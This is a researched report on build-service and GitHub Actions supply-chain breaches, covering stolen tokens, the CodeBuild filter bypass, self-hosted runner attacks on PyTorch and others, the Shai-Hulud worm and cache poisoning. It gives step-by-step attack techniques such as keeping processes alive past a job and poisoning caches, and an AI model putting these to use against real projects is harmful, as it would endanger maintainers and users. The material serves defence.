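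GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reported that in April 2022 someone used stolen OAuth tokens to download private repositories from dozens of organisations. GitHub had issued the tokens to Travis CI and to Heroku, a hosting company with its own build service. GitHub did not believe the tokens had been stolen from its own systems, because it does not store them in a usable form. A service that only checks tokens can store hashes instead, but Travis CI and Heroku had to present the tokens to GitHub, so they needed the originals.

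The victims included npm. GitHub discovered the campaign when someone used an Amazon key to enter npm's production systems, and it believed the attacker had found that key in a private repository downloaded with a stolen token. Heroku's losses were also larger than the first reports suggested. In a notice that Gergely quotes, Heroku told customers that the intruder had also copied a database of secrets for its build service on 7 April. Heroku discovered this on 16 May.

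Hosting companies that build their customers' software have had similar breaches in 2026. In April, an attacker took over an employee's account at Vercel, which builds and hosts websites, and decrypted some customers' environment variables. Vercel's chief executive said the company stored all customers' environment variables "fully encrypted at rest", according to the training organisation SANS, but the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them.

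Vercel (2026) recommends marking secrets as "sensitive", a setting that prevents people from reading the value back. The only thefts it reported were of variables without this mark. The setting is more useful than encryption alone because it leaves fewer ways to request the plain value. But a build that uses the secret still has to receive it, so some part of the system must be able to decrypt it.

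Northflank, another hosting platform, told customers on 30 October to assume that intruders had decrypted all their environment variables. It did not say how the intruders got in, so it is unclear which protection failed. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) adds that some customers had already reported unauthorised use of their keys to AI services. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) reports that thieves had been collecting such keys elsewhere too.

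### Travis CI: secrets for forks and tokens in old logs

On 9 September 2021 a developer at conda-forge, a community project that builds packages for the conda package manager, noticed that pull requests from forks were uploading packages to one of the project's channels. Uploading requires a token, and Travis CI was supposed to withhold tokens from forks. Becker (2021), in *Travis CI Security Incident*, writes that the service had been passing secrets to these builds since about 3 September, exposing the tokens of about 70 package repositories. The token for conda-forge's main channel was not among them. Becker knew of no attack. The project withdrew the packages that had come from pull requests, though he was not completely sure it had found them all.

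Travis CI confirmed in a security bulletin that someone who forked a project could obtain the original project's secrets by opening a pull request and printing files during the build. The bulletin says that the company updated its servers on 3 September to resolve the issue, but this is hard to reconcile with conda-forge's logs. NVD's *CVE-2021-41077*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the period of exposure as 3 to 10 September. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Péter Szilágyi, a developer of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also dated the fix to 10 September and complained that Travis CI had made it silently after three days of pressure. The evidence therefore suggests that the leak began on 3 September rather than ended then.

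Travis CI made secrets available to builds that ran strangers' code, so that code could read them without escaping the build environment. According to the NVD entry, customers' configuration files did not specify this sharing. A project could therefore have followed all of Travis CI's instructions and still exposed its signing keys for a week. The bulletin misleadingly suggested that competitors' services worked similarly, although GitHub already withheld secrets from ordinary runs of pull requests from forks.

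Travis CI's other leak needed no pull request. The company kept the build logs of public projects for years, and anyone could request a log by its number without an account. The numbers ran from about 4 million to 775 million, so a simple program could go through them in order. Aqua Security's *Public Travis CI Logs (Still) Expose Users to Cyber Attacks* describes a 2022 sample of about 8 million requests, 1% of the range, which produced about 73,000 tokens and other credentials.

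Aqua's figure of more than 770 million available logs is probably too high. It counts every number in the range, but only 42% of random requests returned a log, which would make the total about 320 million. This error does not affect the number of credentials, which comes from logs that Aqua retrieved. Many of the credentials still worked, even though the logs went back to 2013. Aqua reported its findings to the companies that had issued the credentials, and some found that at least half were still valid.

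Travis CI had masked most of the secrets in its logs, but Aqua's researchers found about 20 variations of the name `github_token` whose values appeared in full. Other researchers had described the same exposure in 2019, and when Aqua reported it, Travis CI replied that the access was "by design". Travis CI later began requiring a login token for API requests and hiding logs more than a year old by default. People can still read newer logs of public projects on the website unless the owners restrict them.

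Many of these credentials probably leaked without any attacker in the build. The projects' own commands printed them to the logs, masking missed them, and the service stored the logs where the public could read them. Isolating builds from each other would not have prevented these leaks.

### AWS CodeBuild: a filter that matched too much

AWS CodeBuild can start a build whenever someone opens a pull request on GitHub, and by default it keeps the project's GitHub credentials in the build's memory. A public project therefore has to control whose pull requests start builds. In August 2025 the main way to do so was a filter listing trusted people's numeric GitHub IDs. *CodeBreach* describes how Wiz researchers got past the filter in one of AWS's own repositories.

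CodeBuild treated the list of trusted GitHub account IDs as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Such a pattern also matches any longer text that contains a trusted ID, unless it specifies where the text must begin and end. If the trusted ID were 123456, for example, a stranger with the ID 991234567 could also start builds. GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence, and Wiz estimated that a new ID containing any particular six-digit ID becomes available about every five days.

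The researchers waited for a suitable ID number and registered a batch of automated accounts to obtain it. They sent a pull request to the repository of AWS's JavaScript development kit, a library that programs use to work with Amazon's cloud. The change fixed a real problem but also added a dependency that read a GitHub token from the build's memory. The token belonged to an automation account with full control of the repository, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators. They could then have altered the library's next release. Wiz found the library in 66% of cloud environments.

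AWS had already tried to prevent this kind of memory reading after July 2025, when an attacker exploited a badly configured CodeBuild project to put malicious code into a release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. A typing error stopped the code from working. AWS protected the build's memory but overlooked one process, and Wiz took the token from it. AWS has since protected that process too. Wiz still considers it safer to stop untrusted builds from starting, because an attacker who gains higher privileges on the machine can get around memory protection.

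Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025, AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours, and both companies published their accounts on 15 January 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that four repositories had the faulty filter and says AWS found no sign in its logs that anyone else had exploited it. The bulletin attributes the problem to those projects' configuration, not to the CodeBuild service.

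That is correct as far as the filter goes, since CodeBuild applied the pattern as written. But Wiz had found only four active AWS projects with public CodeBuild pages that built pull requests, and AWS's own engineers had got the filter wrong in all four, so other customers probably did too. AWS seems to have accepted part of this argument, because it added a setting that holds outsiders' builds until a maintainer approves them in a comment. In other respects, the case is closer to a pwn request than to the CircleCI breach.

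### How long a stolen credential works

CircleCI advised customers to use OIDC credentials wherever they could. These are short-lived, and a job requests them when it needs them. A customer that had already used them for its cloud account would have had no cloud key in CircleCI's database for the attacker to copy, and none to replace in January.

A stored credential can give a thief a long time to use it. On 12 November 2026 an attacker ran code in the build system of Defang, which deploys software to its customers' cloud accounts, and copied Defang's production credentials. Defang (2026) confirmed the theft only on 23 November, and the credentials worked until it replaced them. The table compares this theft with the others and with the short-lived credentials that a CircleCI job can use on AWS.

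| Credential | What ends the thief's access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Secret stored with Heroku's build service | The owner replaces it | 39 days before Heroku discovered the theft |
| Secret stored with CircleCI | The owner replaces it | 13 days before CircleCI warned its customers |
| Defang's production credentials | The owner replaces them | 11 days before Defang confirmed the theft |
| CircleCI identity token | It expires | One hour |
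| AWS credential obtained with that token | It expires | One hour by default, adjustable from 15 minutes to 12 hours |

CircleCI's *Using OpenID Connect tokens in jobs* and AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* give the limits on the short-lived credentials. A thief can have access for more than an hour because the lifetimes of the identity token and the AWS credential add up. Someone who steals the identity token just before it expires can exchange it for a new AWS credential with the longest duration that the owner's settings allow. If that maximum is one hour, the new credential can last until almost two hours after the identity token was issued, and if it is 12 hours, almost 13. CircleCI's sample configuration asks for a 30-minute credential, but that limits only the one that the job itself obtains.

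The cloud credential that a GitHub job gets from AWS expires after a set time, whether or not the job has finished. GitHub's description of the credential as available only for the duration of the job is therefore not quite right for AWS. If a ten-minute job obtains a one-hour credential at the start, a stolen copy works for another 50 minutes after the job ends.

Even so, a thief who has a few hours to use stolen credentials is much less dangerous than one who has two weeks, particularly if the thief takes thousands at once and has to work out what each is for. The CircleCI attacker copied the data on 22 December, and CircleCI first heard of any misuse a week later. Any OIDC credentials among the stolen data would have expired by then.

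### What OIDC does not prevent

Short token lifetimes help little when the attacker's code is already running in the authorised job. On 11 May 2026, someone published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. TanStack used trusted publishing, so it had no stored npm password to steal. According to OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), the attacker took the token from a runner's memory and published through the project's legitimate OIDC link without changing the publishing workflow.

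OIDC would probably not have stopped the Defang attacker either. Defang's production environment trusted any commit with a release tag. The attacker controlled a GitHub app with more permissions than it needed, and used it to push a commit and tag it as a release. An OIDC rule based on release tags would have trusted the same commit. The attacker would then have had to copy the database before the credential expired, or tag another release to get a new one. The activity Defang could see lasted about four and a half hours, so the expiry might have been only an inconvenience.

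The protection OIDC gives also depends on the rule the owner writes at the cloud provider. In CircleCI's basic instructions for Amazon, this rule checks only which organisation a token comes from. Limits on the project or branch come later, under "advanced usage". An owner who stops after the basic steps lets every project in the organisation use the same access, so hostile code in a neglected test project could reach the production account.

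CircleCI also puts the identity token in the job's environment variables, so a line of code like the one in Codecov's altered uploader would capture it. Builds of forks get a token only if the project's owner has chosen to pass secrets to them. Owners who do so must check the repository listed in the token, or a stranger's build may be able to use the project's cloud account.

An attacker can also use a short-lived credential to create a long-lived one, if its permissions allow that. The wfx-loot stealer tried this on Amazon's cloud. A narrow role, such as one that can upload a website but not create users or keys, is therefore as important as a short lifetime.

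OIDC still requires customers to trust the build service, because the cloud provider accepts any identity token the service signs, as long as it satisfies the customer's access rule. An intruder who stole the signing key could therefore forge tokens that met those rules. CircleCI reported no such theft, and a service could recover from one more easily than from a theft of customers' stored credentials, because it could replace its own key instead of asking every customer to replace theirs. But it would have to notice the theft first, and in 2022 CircleCI discovered its breach only after a customer warned it. The warning concerned a GitHub OAuth token that CircleCI held to work with the customer's repositories. OIDC access to a cloud account would not have replaced that token.

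Some companies avoid storing secrets with the build service. Gergely gives the example of Buildkite, which coordinates builds but has customers run them on their own machines, and stores neither source code nor secrets. An intruder who copied Buildkite's databases would find much less than CircleCI's attacker did. But customers take on the risks of self-hosted runners, which are greatest for public repositories.

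## Live demonstrations on self-hosted runners, including PyTorch

GitHub keeps jobs apart on its hosted runners, but anyone who runs build jobs on their own machines has to do this themselves. In 2023 and 2024, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski attacked real repositories whose owners had not done so and reported the results to them, usually for a reward. Khan, who later pointed out the flaw in Nx's workflow, started with one of GitHub's own repositories. Within weeks, he and Stawinski had also obtained credentials for publishing PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. In both attacks, GitHub withheld secrets from the outsider's pull request, as it had promised. The first credential worth stealing came from one of the project's own jobs, which ran later on the same machine.

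### Why projects run their own machines

Some tests need particular hardware, because the only sure way to find out whether code works on a given processor is to run it there. Some of PyTorch's machines had "rocm-amd" in their names, after ROCm, AMD's software for computing on its graphics processors. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, had machines with ARM processors. AI projects also often need more computing power than hosted runners offer, according to *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, published by Praetorian, the security company where Khan and Stawinski both worked in 2023.

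Other projects need a machine inside a private network. GitHub's own repository, for example, built software on a private cloud of Mac computers that a hosted runner could not reach.

Projects may also self-host runners to save money. As of January 2026, GitHub did not charge for jobs on self-hosted runners. It had announced a fee but postponed it after users objected, according to *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors* (Pellitteri and Lo Prete, 2026). Public projects already get standard hosted runners free, so hardware is usually the better reason for them to self-host.

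Setting up a self-hosted runner takes a few minutes. The owner downloads GitHub's runner program, registers the machine with a token and leaves the program running. The steps GitHub displays produce a persistent runner, and setting up an ephemeral one takes extra work.

### What one job can leave for the next

Suppose a project has one such machine, and an outsider's pull request starts a test job on it with a read-only token and no secrets. The outsider's code launches a second program, which keeps running after the tests finish. Later, a release job starts on the same machine, and GitHub sends that job the publishing token. The leftover program can then read the token from the disk or, with administrator rights, from the release job's memory.

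When a job ends, the runner stops any leftover processes, which it identifies by a tracking value in their environment variables. But the job's code controls those variables, so it can change the value and keep a process running. An attacker may not need a running process. Changes to files also survive the job, so the outsider's code could replace a program that the release job will use.

GitHub's defaults let outsiders reach these machines. Any workflow in a repository can use a runner attached to that repository, including a workflow from a fork's pull request. Outsiders can edit the workflow file in a `pull_request` run, including the line that specifies the machine, so even a project that used its own machine only for releases was exposed. The main obstacle was the approval rule, but by default it exempted past contributors.

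Requiring a reviewer to approve a job before it gets an environment's secrets doesn't solve the problem. GitHub acknowledges that these jobs face the same risks on a self-hosted runner. The reviewer would be approving a genuine release and couldn't tell from the request that an attacker's program was already on the machine.

Since introducing self-hosted runners, GitHub had advised in its documentation against using them on public repositories, but the setup page had no prominent warning. GitHub's own staff had either missed the advice or decided not to follow it.

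### GitHub's runner images

GitHub makes each hosted runner from an image, a template containing the operating system and the tools that jobs commonly need. It builds these images from code in a public repository called runner-images. Khan found in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that this repository had persistent self-hosted runners attached, with the default approval setting, from February 2023 until 25 July 2023.

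Khan created a new GitHub account on 17 July and submitted a one-character correction the next day. GitHub merged it on 20 July, which made him a contributor. On 21 July he opened a draft pull request that altered a workflow for checking the format of files. The workflow normally ran on a hosted machine, but Khan changed it to run on GitHub's self-hosted machines and execute a script he had written.

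The script installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program and connected it to a private repository of Khan's, from which he could send the machine more commands. He chose this program because he didn't know what firewall or security software he would face. The machine already had to contact GitHub for its normal jobs, so a firewall that allowed those jobs would probably allow his commands too.

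He had timed the pull request to come shortly before a nightly build. When the build started, he copied its GITHUB_TOKEN, which the checkout action had written to disk. The token had write access to the repository, and he used it to delete the logs of his own runs. He also copied administrator credentials for the Mac cloud from a script that the build had left on disk while running.

A mistake by Khan shows how little the runner cleans between jobs. On a Linux machine, he installed his program in the directory where jobs keep the project's code, and the next build deleted it when it emptied that directory. The program would have survived in the home directory, where he had intended to put it.

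He kept his access for five days, until after GitHub had confirmed his report and begun making fixes. GitHub had not detected him before he reported the problem on 22 July. It paid him $20,000 in November.

Khan believes an attacker could very likely have put malicious code into the images behind all of GitHub's hosted runners and those of Microsoft's Azure Pipelines, though he did not try. He had found a workflow that approved and merged changes using a GitHub employee's token, and he thought a small change would have gone unnoticed in a repository that released new images every week. But he concedes that only GitHub knows whether something else would have stopped it. He also did not know whether the images he could have altered directly were the ones GitHub used. He confirmed he could reach the login page of the Mac cloud, but he did not log in.

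The theft of credentials is therefore certain, but the attack on every hosted runner is only plausible. That possibility still matters for the security of hosted runners in general, because a new virtual machine contains whatever was in its image, even though it keeps nothing from the previous job.

### PyTorch: from a typo to the release credentials

After reporting the problem to GitHub, Khan teamed up with Stawinski to look for the same weakness elsewhere. They found most of their targets with Gato, a program that Khan and two colleagues had written to search workflow files and logs for self-hosted runners. Anyone can download the logs of a public repository, so the two researchers could plan an attack before doing anything the owners might notice.

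The same machine names recurred in PyTorch's logs, which suggested that the machines were persistent. Its pull request history showed that past contributors' workflows had run without approval. The project also used several valuable secrets, including cloud keys and the personal access tokens of the bot accounts that did its routine work.

The researchers first needed to become contributors, so they corrected a typo in a documentation file. After PyTorch merged the correction, they opened a draft pull request with an altered workflow. The draft status kept GitHub from notifying the maintainers. The workflow ran on three types of self-hosted machine and installed the same kind of second runner that Khan had used against GitHub. On one machine, they checked their permissions and found they had full administrator rights.

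They now controlled a machine but had no useful credentials, so they waited for another job. PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, and soon one of the project's own jobs arrived with a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to the repository. They copied the token from the disk. The token would expire when the job ended, but they could take another from a later job. They used the first token to delete the logs of their pull request, and then added Stawinski's name to the title of PyTorch's latest release.

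The bots' tokens were harder to get because they were never on a self-hosted machine. A weekly workflow used them on a hosted runner, and a GITHUB_TOKEN cannot change a workflow file. But the workflow called a script in the repository that the token could change. The researchers created a branch with an altered copy of the script and used a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN to start the workflow on that branch. GitHub gave the job its secrets, and the altered script encrypted the two bot tokens so that only the researchers could read them, then printed them to the public log.

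The attacker behind the Nx theft used almost the same method two years later. In both cases the hosted runner was fresh and correctly isolated, but the branch that the job was configured to use contained the hostile code.

The two bot tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, including private ones. The researchers then repeated the method to get a pair of Amazon cloud keys. They used these to list the contents of a storage area, found PyTorch releases in it and confirmed that they could write to it.

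The demonstration proved less than an attacker might have achieved, because the researchers stopped before doing damage.

| Target | What the researchers did | What they concluded an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Release page on GitHub | Changed a release's title | Add or replace the files that users download |
| Main source code | Ran their own code from a new branch | Propose a change with one bot's token, approve it with another's and have a third bot merge it |
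| Cloud storage | Listed the files and confirmed write access | Replace releases stored there |
| Other PyTorch repositories | Checked which ones the tokens could reach | Hide malicious code in a project with fewer reviewers |

The first conclusion is the best supported, because changing a release's title requires the same permission as changing its files. The researchers based the second on earlier pull requests that bots had handled this way, but they did not test it. Praetorian's later summary said that the researchers "could contribute code directly to the main branch", which readers might take to mean that they had done so. The researchers were also unsure who downloaded releases from the cloud storage, so replacing those files could have caused anything from negligible to severe harm.

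Several ordinary precautions would have interrupted the attack. If the jobs on the persistent machines had held read-only tokens, the researchers could not have created the branch or started the weekly workflow. If PyTorch had kept the bot tokens in an environment restricted to the main branch, the altered script would have run without them. Since June 2026, owners have also been able to use an execution policy to limit who can start workflows by hand. GitHub recommends allowing only maintainers to do so, which is aimed at the step where the researchers started the weekly workflow.

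### How Meta and Google responded

On 9 August 2023, Stawinski and Khan reported the PyTorch attack to Meta, which handled security reports for the project. Meta said in October that it considered the problem mitigated. The researchers disagreed and heard nothing more of substance until they complained in December. Meta then paid them $5,000, plus 10% for the delay, and they published the details in January 2024.

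Earlier in 2023, another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on a single PyTorch runner and reported it without stealing secrets. The machines remained unsecured after his report. He received $10,000, almost twice the reward for the later attack, though he had demonstrated a smaller part of the same chain. The size of a reward is evidently a poor guide to how serious an attack was.

The simplest fix was to require approval for every outsider's run, but PyTorch had about 3,500 contributors, so this would have meant a lot of work and delay. The project added several other controls instead. Stawinski and Khan said they hadn't studied these closely enough to judge them.

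Google responded more quickly. Praetorian reported on 1 August 2023 that TensorFlow had a persistent ARM machine open to past contributors. The same machine ran jobs with a write-enabled GITHUB_TOKEN and a job that held a token for publishing to PyPI. Google accepted the report on 14 August. That month it began requiring approval for all pull requests from forks. It also made the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only in workflows that used the project's own machines.

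For TensorFlow, the researchers worked out the whole attack chain from public logs and workflow files rather than carrying it out, because they were worried about disrupting Google's systems. This convinced Google without exposing anyone's credentials, but Praetorian could not tell from the logs whether the machine could reach Google's internal network. At PyTorch, by contrast, the researchers learned how much the bot tokens could do by stealing and inspecting them.

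The researchers also went so far at PyTorch because other companies had responded vaguely to reports that stopped at showing that a stranger could run code on a runner. Those reports left the consequences unclear. When an owner takes such a report seriously, as Google did, researchers have much less reason to run a more intrusive test.

### DeepSpeed, Intel and the wider campaign

*Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, the slides for a 2024 conference talk by Khan and Stawinski, describes an attack on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large AI models. They again submitted a typo correction, followed by a malicious pull request. This time the runner was inside Microsoft's corporate network, and it gave them a developer's privileges and a foothold in Active Directory, the system that manages the company's accounts and computers. The network access was more important than the build secrets,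 because a criminal could have tried to move from there to other machines without stealing any secrets.

Khan's 2024 attack on the chip maker Intel began with a pwn request, so he did not need to fix a typo first. A `pull_request_target` workflow ran his code in a job that held a personal access token with every permission enabled. He used a persistent runner mainly because Intel's private GitHub organisations accepted its network address. Inside those organisations, he found a repository that all employees could write to, and whose branch protection did not cover branches with names of a particular form. One of the repository's secrets belonged to a bot that administered Intel's entire GitHub account. With that secret, he could have deleted organisations containing more than 120,000 repositories, or made private code public.

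A self-hosted runner was only one part of the Intel attack, and the tokens probably mattered more. Khan and Stawinski found that 79% of the active personal access tokens in two Intel organisations had no expiry date. An ephemeral runner would have made it harder for Khan to search the private organisations, but he would still have obtained an extremely powerful token from the first job.

Legit Security's *GitHub PyTorch and more organizations found vulnerable to self hosted runner attacks* also lists the cryptocurrency company Chia Networks among the affected organisations. Other researchers obtained similar results, so the attacks did not depend on skills unique to Khan and Stawinski. Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, used the Haskell programming language and the cryptocurrency project Scroll as examples to show how outsiders could get from a pull request into an internal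 network.

Khan and Stawinski count more than 20 reports in their campaign, while Praetorian mentions "dozens" and puts the total rewards at over $250,000. Khan says one reward made up $100,000 of that, so a typical one was much smaller. Khan (2024) stresses in *BlackHat 2024 and DEF CON 32 Preview* that he and Stawinski did the research independently of their employers.

These totals do not measure how common the weakness was, because the researchers picked repositories that Gato had flagged and preferred companies that paid well for reports. They have not said how many flagged repositories they examined and rejected, or how often an attack failed. Confidentiality agreements cover most of their reports. Even in this favourable selection, Khan writes, access that could threaten an organisation's existence "was not the norm".

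Researchers who earn more for serious findings have a reason to describe the worst thing an attacker might do, so it is best to rely on the steps they carried out and treat the rest as informed guesses. At PyTorch, Khan and Stawinski showed that the combination of a persistent runner, a lenient approval setting and an overpowered job token led from a corrected typo to the release credentials. An owner might reasonably have considered each of these a minor departure from good practice, and Khan and Stawinski agree that each is minor on its own.

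It is much less clear whether criminals had found the same route first. Stawinski said that he and Khan got to PyTorch before any malicious attacker, but an earlier intruder could have deleted their own logs, as he and Khan did. Khan had done the same at GitHub and gone undetected.

### The default approval setting since 2023

The researchers recommended requiring approval for all outside contributors wherever a public repository uses self-hosted runners. GitHub has offered this setting for years, but as of August 2026 its default still required approval only for people who had never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository. GitHub had changed several other defaults, but its July 2026 list of recent security changes did not include a change to this one.

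GitHub's documentation now describes the typo trick. It warns that a malicious user could qualify by getting a maintainer to merge any harmless change, even as part of someone else's pull request. It also says that owners of self-hosted runners need other protection whichever approval setting they choose.

The lenient default is reasonable for hosted runners, where approving every run would take maintainers' time and add little protection. It is much less reasonable for repositories with self-hosted runners. GitHub knows which repositories have them and could apply a stricter default only to those.

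The programmer Willison (2024) suggested a different change after reading about PyTorch. He wanted GitHub to make it clearer to maintainers what they grant when they approve a contributor's pull request. This would help when the contributor is a stranger who has just corrected a typo, but a maintainer who sees the same notice on every small correction may soon stop reading it.

Requiring approval would not have made the attacks impossible. Khan points out that an attacker could hide hostile code in a large, genuine-looking pull request and hope that a maintainer approves it. On a persistent runner, one such mistake would give the attacker access to all later jobs.

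GitHub now lets an organisation stop people from attaching runners to individual repositories, but workflows can still use organisation-level runners. GitHub's automatic hold on suspicious runs might catch a pull request like Khan's, though GitHub designed it for a different kind of attack. Houwing notes that many of GitHub's protections from the past year are optional for existing organisations, which are the ones most likely to have old runners that nobody has reviewed.

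### Ephemeral runners as a remedy

The PyTorch attack depended on the researchers' code staying on the runner until the next job's token was issued, which an ephemeral runner prevents. If PyTorch had used a clean machine for every job, the code would have found nothing of the project's except a read-only token for a public repository. As explained earlier, the owner has to wipe the machine as well as register the runner as ephemeral.

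Runners are easiest to make ephemeral when they are virtual machines. A physical computer with a special graphics processor takes longer to restore to a clean state, so the projects with the best reason to run their own hardware may have the most trouble resetting it between jobs. They may also be tempted to save time by letting jobs share a working directory, which would give each job access to files left by the previous one.

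It also does little to protect the internal network. At DeepSpeed, even a machine that lasted for one job would have given the attacker some time inside Microsoft's network. Pellitteri and Lo Prete therefore recommend limiting which internal services a runner can reach, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Khan and Stawinski advise companies not to share runners between public and private repositories.

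Khan reports that he and Stawinski also developed techniques for attacking ephemeral runners managed by Actions Runner Controller, a tool that creates them on Kubernetes. He gives no details, so it is unclear whether the techniques broke the separation between jobs or used something a single job could already reach.

Praetorian also suggests that projects that must let outsiders use their hardware put the machines in a group that accepts only certain workflows from a protected branch. This prevents an outsider from writing a new workflow for the machine, as Khan did. The approved workflow may still have to build and test the outsider's code, so Praetorian recommends ephemeral runners and required approval as well.

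### Victims' computers registered as runners

On 24 November 2025, attackers used Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, to turn victims' own computers into self-hosted runners so that they could keep control of the machines. This worked even if the victims had never used self-hosted runners before.

Microsoft found that a script in the infected packages downloaded GitHub's runner program during installation and set up a runner named "SHA1Hulud". Pellitteri and Lo Prete describe how the attackers then sent commands to this runner. If the worm found a suitable GitHub token on the computer, it used the token to create a public repository in the victim's account and registered the computer as that repository's runner. It also added a workflow that was deliberately open to script injection. When someone posted a message in the repository's discussion section, the workflow pasted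 the text into a shell script, and the victim's computer ran any commands in it.

The attackers did not need their own server for this, and the computer's traffic with GitHub looked ordinary. Because the repository was public, other people who found it could probably have sent commands too.

Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud V2 Poses Risk to NPM Supply Chain* counted more than 700 infected packages, over 27,000 malicious repositories and about 14,000 exposed secrets from 487 organisations, all within hours of the worm's discovery. There must have been fewer runners than repositories, because the worm created the repository first and registered the computer as a runner only if the stolen token also had permission to manage workflows. Restarting the computer stopped the runner. The attackers could have used GitHub's own tools to make it start automatically, but they hadn't done so in the cases that Pellitteri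 and Lo Prete observed.

Security researchers had already described most of this method. Praetorian's *From Self-Hosted GitHub Runner to Self-Hosted Backdoor* covered using runners to keep access to a company's systems, and Khan and Stawinski had installed extra runners on GitHub's and PyTorch's machines in 2023. The worm changed the same tracking value to prevent the runner from stopping the worm's processes. The worm's developers may have learned the technique from these publications or worked it out from GitHub's documentation and the runner's public source code.

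Pellitteri and Lo Prete know of no legitimate reason to set the tracking value as the worm did, so that setting is a good sign of an attack. They also advise companies to list their registered runners and search GitHub's audit log for unexpected registrations. A company that checked only its own organisation could have missed Shai-Hulud's runners, because the worm registered them to new repositories in employees' personal accounts. To find them, the company would have had to search the employees' computers, where the worm had installed the runner program in a hidden folder.

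## Cache poisoning: from a job without secrets to one that has them

An ephemeral runner removes whatever an attacker left on the machine, but jobs on separate machines often restore the same files from a build cache that GitHub keeps for the repository. In cache poisoning, an attacker who controls a job with no valuable credentials puts altered files in that cache. If a job with a publishing credential later restores and runs them, the attacker can take the credential. Researchers and criminals have both used this technique, and GitHub's defaults allowed it until June 2026.

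### How jobs store and find cached files

A fresh machine has none of a project's dependencies, so every job would have to download them again even though they rarely change. A cache step saves them after one run and restores them in later ones. According to *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (2026), the workflow's author specifies a path to the files and a key that identifies the stored entry. A JavaScript project might use this step:

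```yaml
- uses: actions/cache@v4
  with:
    path: ~/.npm
    key: Linux-npm-${{ hashFiles('package-lock.json') }}
```

`package-lock.json` lists the exact version of every dependency, and `hashFiles` computes a hash of it. The key stays the same as long as the list does, so each job restores the existing entry. When a dependency changes, the job finds no entry with the new key, so it downloads the packages and saves a new entry.

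A cache key's hash comes from the list of dependencies, not from the stored files, so it does not protect those files the way pinning protects an action. Khan found in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) that GitHub's cache service did not check whether the files were related to that list, so a job could save any files under any unused key.

Every job receives a token for the cache service, even if its workflow has no cache step. Making the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only does not restrict the cache token, which hostile code can take from the runner's memory. When another job restores a cache entry, GitHub's cache action unpacks the archive without checking that it contains only the files named in the step's `path` setting. An entry meant for downloaded packages can therefore overwrite the project's build script.

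GitHub separates caches by branch. A job can restore entries from its own branch and the default branch, but not from an unrelated one. Jobs on the default branch cannot restore entries saved by an ordinary `pull_request` run. A `pull_request_target` job runs in the context of the default branch, so every job in the repository used to be able to restore whatever it saved.

In a conference talk, *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, Woodruff (2025) described the separation between branches as much weaker, saying that they could overwrite each other's caches because the runner itself supplies the branch name. But Khan had sent his own requests to the cache service and found that GitHub's servers enforced the boundary. Khan is probably right, since GitHub's later fix relies on it.

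### Two jobs, two machines and one cache

Suppose that in early 2026 the maintainers of a small JavaScript library test outsiders' pull requests in a `pull_request_target` job. They know about pwn requests, so they give the job a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets. A separate release job, which a maintainer starts by hand, holds the npm publishing token. Both jobs use the cache step above.

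On Monday an outsider sends a pull request with hostile code in one of the tests. The code is meant to replace the cache entry that the release job will restore. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, and deleting one requires a token with write access, so the code saves junk until the repository's cache exceeds its 10 GB limit. GitHub then deletes the least recently used entries, soon including the real one. The hostile code then saves an archive under the same key, containing an altered copy of the library's build script. The tests pass and GitHub destroys the machine.

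On Friday a maintainer starts a release. GitHub creates a new machine, and the job checks out code the maintainers have reviewed. The cache step finds the outsider's entry and unpacks it over that code. The job then runs the outsider's version of the build script, which can copy the publishing token or add malware to the package.

The outsider's code first reached a machine that held the token when the release job restored it from the cache. Closing the pull request on Tuesday would not have prevented this, and a maintainer searching the repository would not find the altered script. If the test job had used `pull_request`, the release job could not have restored the outsider's cache entry.

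An attacker does not always need to fill the cache. Khan pointed out that they can read an open Dependabot pull request, calculate the key the project will need after the merge, and save a poisoned entry under that key in advance.

### Khan's first test on Angular

Khan came across the problem while building a tool to find pwn requests. The tool kept flagging workflows that ran outsiders' code with a read-only token and no secrets. He had taken these for false alarms, and he says that he, like most developers, thought this setup was secure.

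One such workflow belonged to Angular, Google's web application framework. The workflow ran code from outsiders' pull requests to test it on Sauce Labs, an external testing service, and exposed only one secret, a token for that service. Khan reported the problem to Google on 5 March 2024. Google could not reproduce the attack in a copy of the repository, so it let him try it on the real one.

On 9 March he overfilled the cache and planted an entry containing an altered `package.json`, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and commands. The attack worked, but it also broke Angular's builds, because Angular had changed its own copy of the file since he prepared his a few days earlier and the two no longer matched. He told Google which entries to delete. Google paid him $1,000, because the impact was limited to Angular's documentation websites.

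A scheduled Angular job ran Khan's command from the poisoned file, which shows that code can cross from one job to another, but Khan went no further. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, wrote that Khan had compromised the production deployment secrets of many projects, but Khan's own account of Angular supports only the weaker claim that he could have reached them.

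He found the same weakness in several other projects. Mozilla paid him $3,000 for finding a way to alter its reference site for web developers. At the security company Chainguard, the release job used OIDC instead of a stored cloud key to reach the key for signing releases, so poisoned files in that job could still have given an attacker access to the signing key.

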